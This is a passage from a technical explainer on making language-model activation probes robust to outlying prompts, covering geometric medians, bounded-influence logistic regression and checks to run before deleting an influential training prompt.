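Each prompt pulls on m with a force of 1, however far away it is. The median has no closed-form solution. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) describes the usual method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted mean, weighting each point by one over its distance from the current estimate.

In the earlier dataset where every prompt has a private component, a correctly placed prompt with a component of 50 turned the difference of means by 24 degrees. Replacing the two means with geometric medians reduces the turn to 2.6 degrees, the same as for a prompt with the ordinary component of 5.

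*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the mean and the geometric median on real activations for a related purpose, centring activations before training a sparse autoencoder. This type of network breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The two averages agreed closely on 15 of the 19 models tested. On the other four, a few tokens with very large norms distorted the mean. On three of these four, centring with the mean increased the share of features that never activate. With the geometric median, the share was at most 2.3 per cent on all four. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed means did about as well. The paper's averages pool tokens from all positions, so a class's mean would probably differ less from its geometric median if only last-token activations were used.

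The median stays within a finite distance of the good data as long as fewer than half the points are bad. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) gives the constant. If at most B of n points are bad, the median lies within

2(1 + B/(n − 2B))

times the good points' average distance from their own mean. With one bad point in 100, the factor is 2.02. This is weak protection for a probe, since that average distance can be several times ‖δ‖. The toy result above is much better than the guarantee.

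The exact deletion formula also doesn't work for a geometric median, which can discard real information. If the distribution is symmetric, the median coincides with the mean. But suppose 80 of 100 positive prompts have one activation and 20 have another. The mean lies a fifth of the way from the first activation to the second, but the median lies exactly on the first, so the probe doesn't reflect the other 20 prompts. Standardising the activations first also gives a different median, even after converting back to the original units, because it changes the distances. Other robust averages have their own drawbacks, and most of them barely improved on the mean in Anderson and colleagues' steering tests.

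### A less sensitive logistic regression

The influence of a misclassified prompt on logistic regression grows with its norm, to first order without limit. Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll, in *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*, impose a limit b by multiplying each observation's push by a weight

w = min(1, b/(|r|·√(xᵀB⁻¹x))).

Here r is the residual minus a correction that keeps clipping from biasing the fit when the model is correct, and B is a matrix estimated from the data that sets the scale for x. The weight depends on the product of residual and distance, so an activation with a large norm keeps its full weight if the probe classifies it correctly and confidently.

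Limiting influence makes the estimated slopes less precise. On Pregibon's data about blood vessels, a limit of 3.2√p, where p is the number of coefficients, gave cases 4 and 18 weights of 0.25 and 0.29. The slopes rose from 5.22 and 4.63 to 9.98 and 8.85, and their standard errors more than doubled. Without those two cases the classes hardly overlap, so the data no longer determine how steep the fit should be. The direction of the slope vector changed by less than a tenth of a degree, consistent with the small angles reported above for these cases.

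The choice of b can matter a great deal. At b = 3.7√p, with the same correction, both cases kept weights above 0.8 and the slopes were almost unchanged. Künsch and colleagues suggest using this sensitivity as a diagnostic by starting with b = 5√p, lowering it in steps of 0.5√p, and watching which observations lose weight and how fast the standard errors grow.

Language-model probes raise two problems. The first is that the estimated B has no inverse when a probe has more coefficients than training prompts. Künsch and colleagues show that influence stays bounded for any choice of B, so a fixed B such as the identity would still work, though the result would no longer be optimal in their sense. The second, harder problem is that a probe with so many coefficients fits nearly every training prompt, including bad ones, so few residuals are large enough for the limit to apply.

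Weights that depend on the activation alone avoid this. *Privacy-Preserving Parametric Inference* (Avella-Medina, 2018) describes such a method by Cantoni and Ronchetti, which limits the residual and separately applies a weight w(x) that shrinks for extreme inputs. The glmrob function in the R package robustbase implements it. But w(x) also shrinks for correctly labeled prompts with long activations, and these may be among the most informative.

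### Influential or wrong?

High influence does not show that a prompt is a mistake. Künsch and colleagues also analysed data on 150 people, 24 of whom took part in the US food stamp programme. Their method reduced the weight of nine people, all from a group of 17. Without that group, the data would be perfectly separable once tenancy is dropped as a predictor, so the fit depended on these apparent outliers. Only six of the 24 participants were tenants, and removing those six would have made it impossible to estimate the effect of tenancy.

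A handful of data points can also change the result of a large study. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding about a microcredit trial with more than 16,500 households, in which dropping 15 households reversed the sign of the result and made it statistically significant. This is a reason to doubt that the conclusion generalises, but it gives little evidence about whether those 15 records contain errors.

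Before deleting a prompt, researchers should read it and check its label. They should then check that the activation was taken at the intended token, that the tokeniser did not cut the prompt off, and that any average over tokens excluded the first one. If the prompt belongs to a contrastive pair, they should check its partner in the same way, and if they delete one, they should normally delete both.

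Correcting a wrong label keeps the data point. If the extraction went wrong, rerunning it may be enough. If both are right and the prompt is just rare, what to do depends on whether similar prompts will occur when the probe is in use. For example, a detector of dangerous requests that was trained on only one request in an unusual format needs more examples of that format, and adding them also reduces the influence of the first. Deleting the prompt would make the direction look more stable but could cause the detector to miss such requests.

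If it is still unclear whether to remove a prompt, researchers can fit the probe with and without it and compare the two versions on new prompts, including some that resemble the doubtful one. These new prompts should not also serve as the final test set, because choosing deletions by their effect on the test score makes that score too optimistic.
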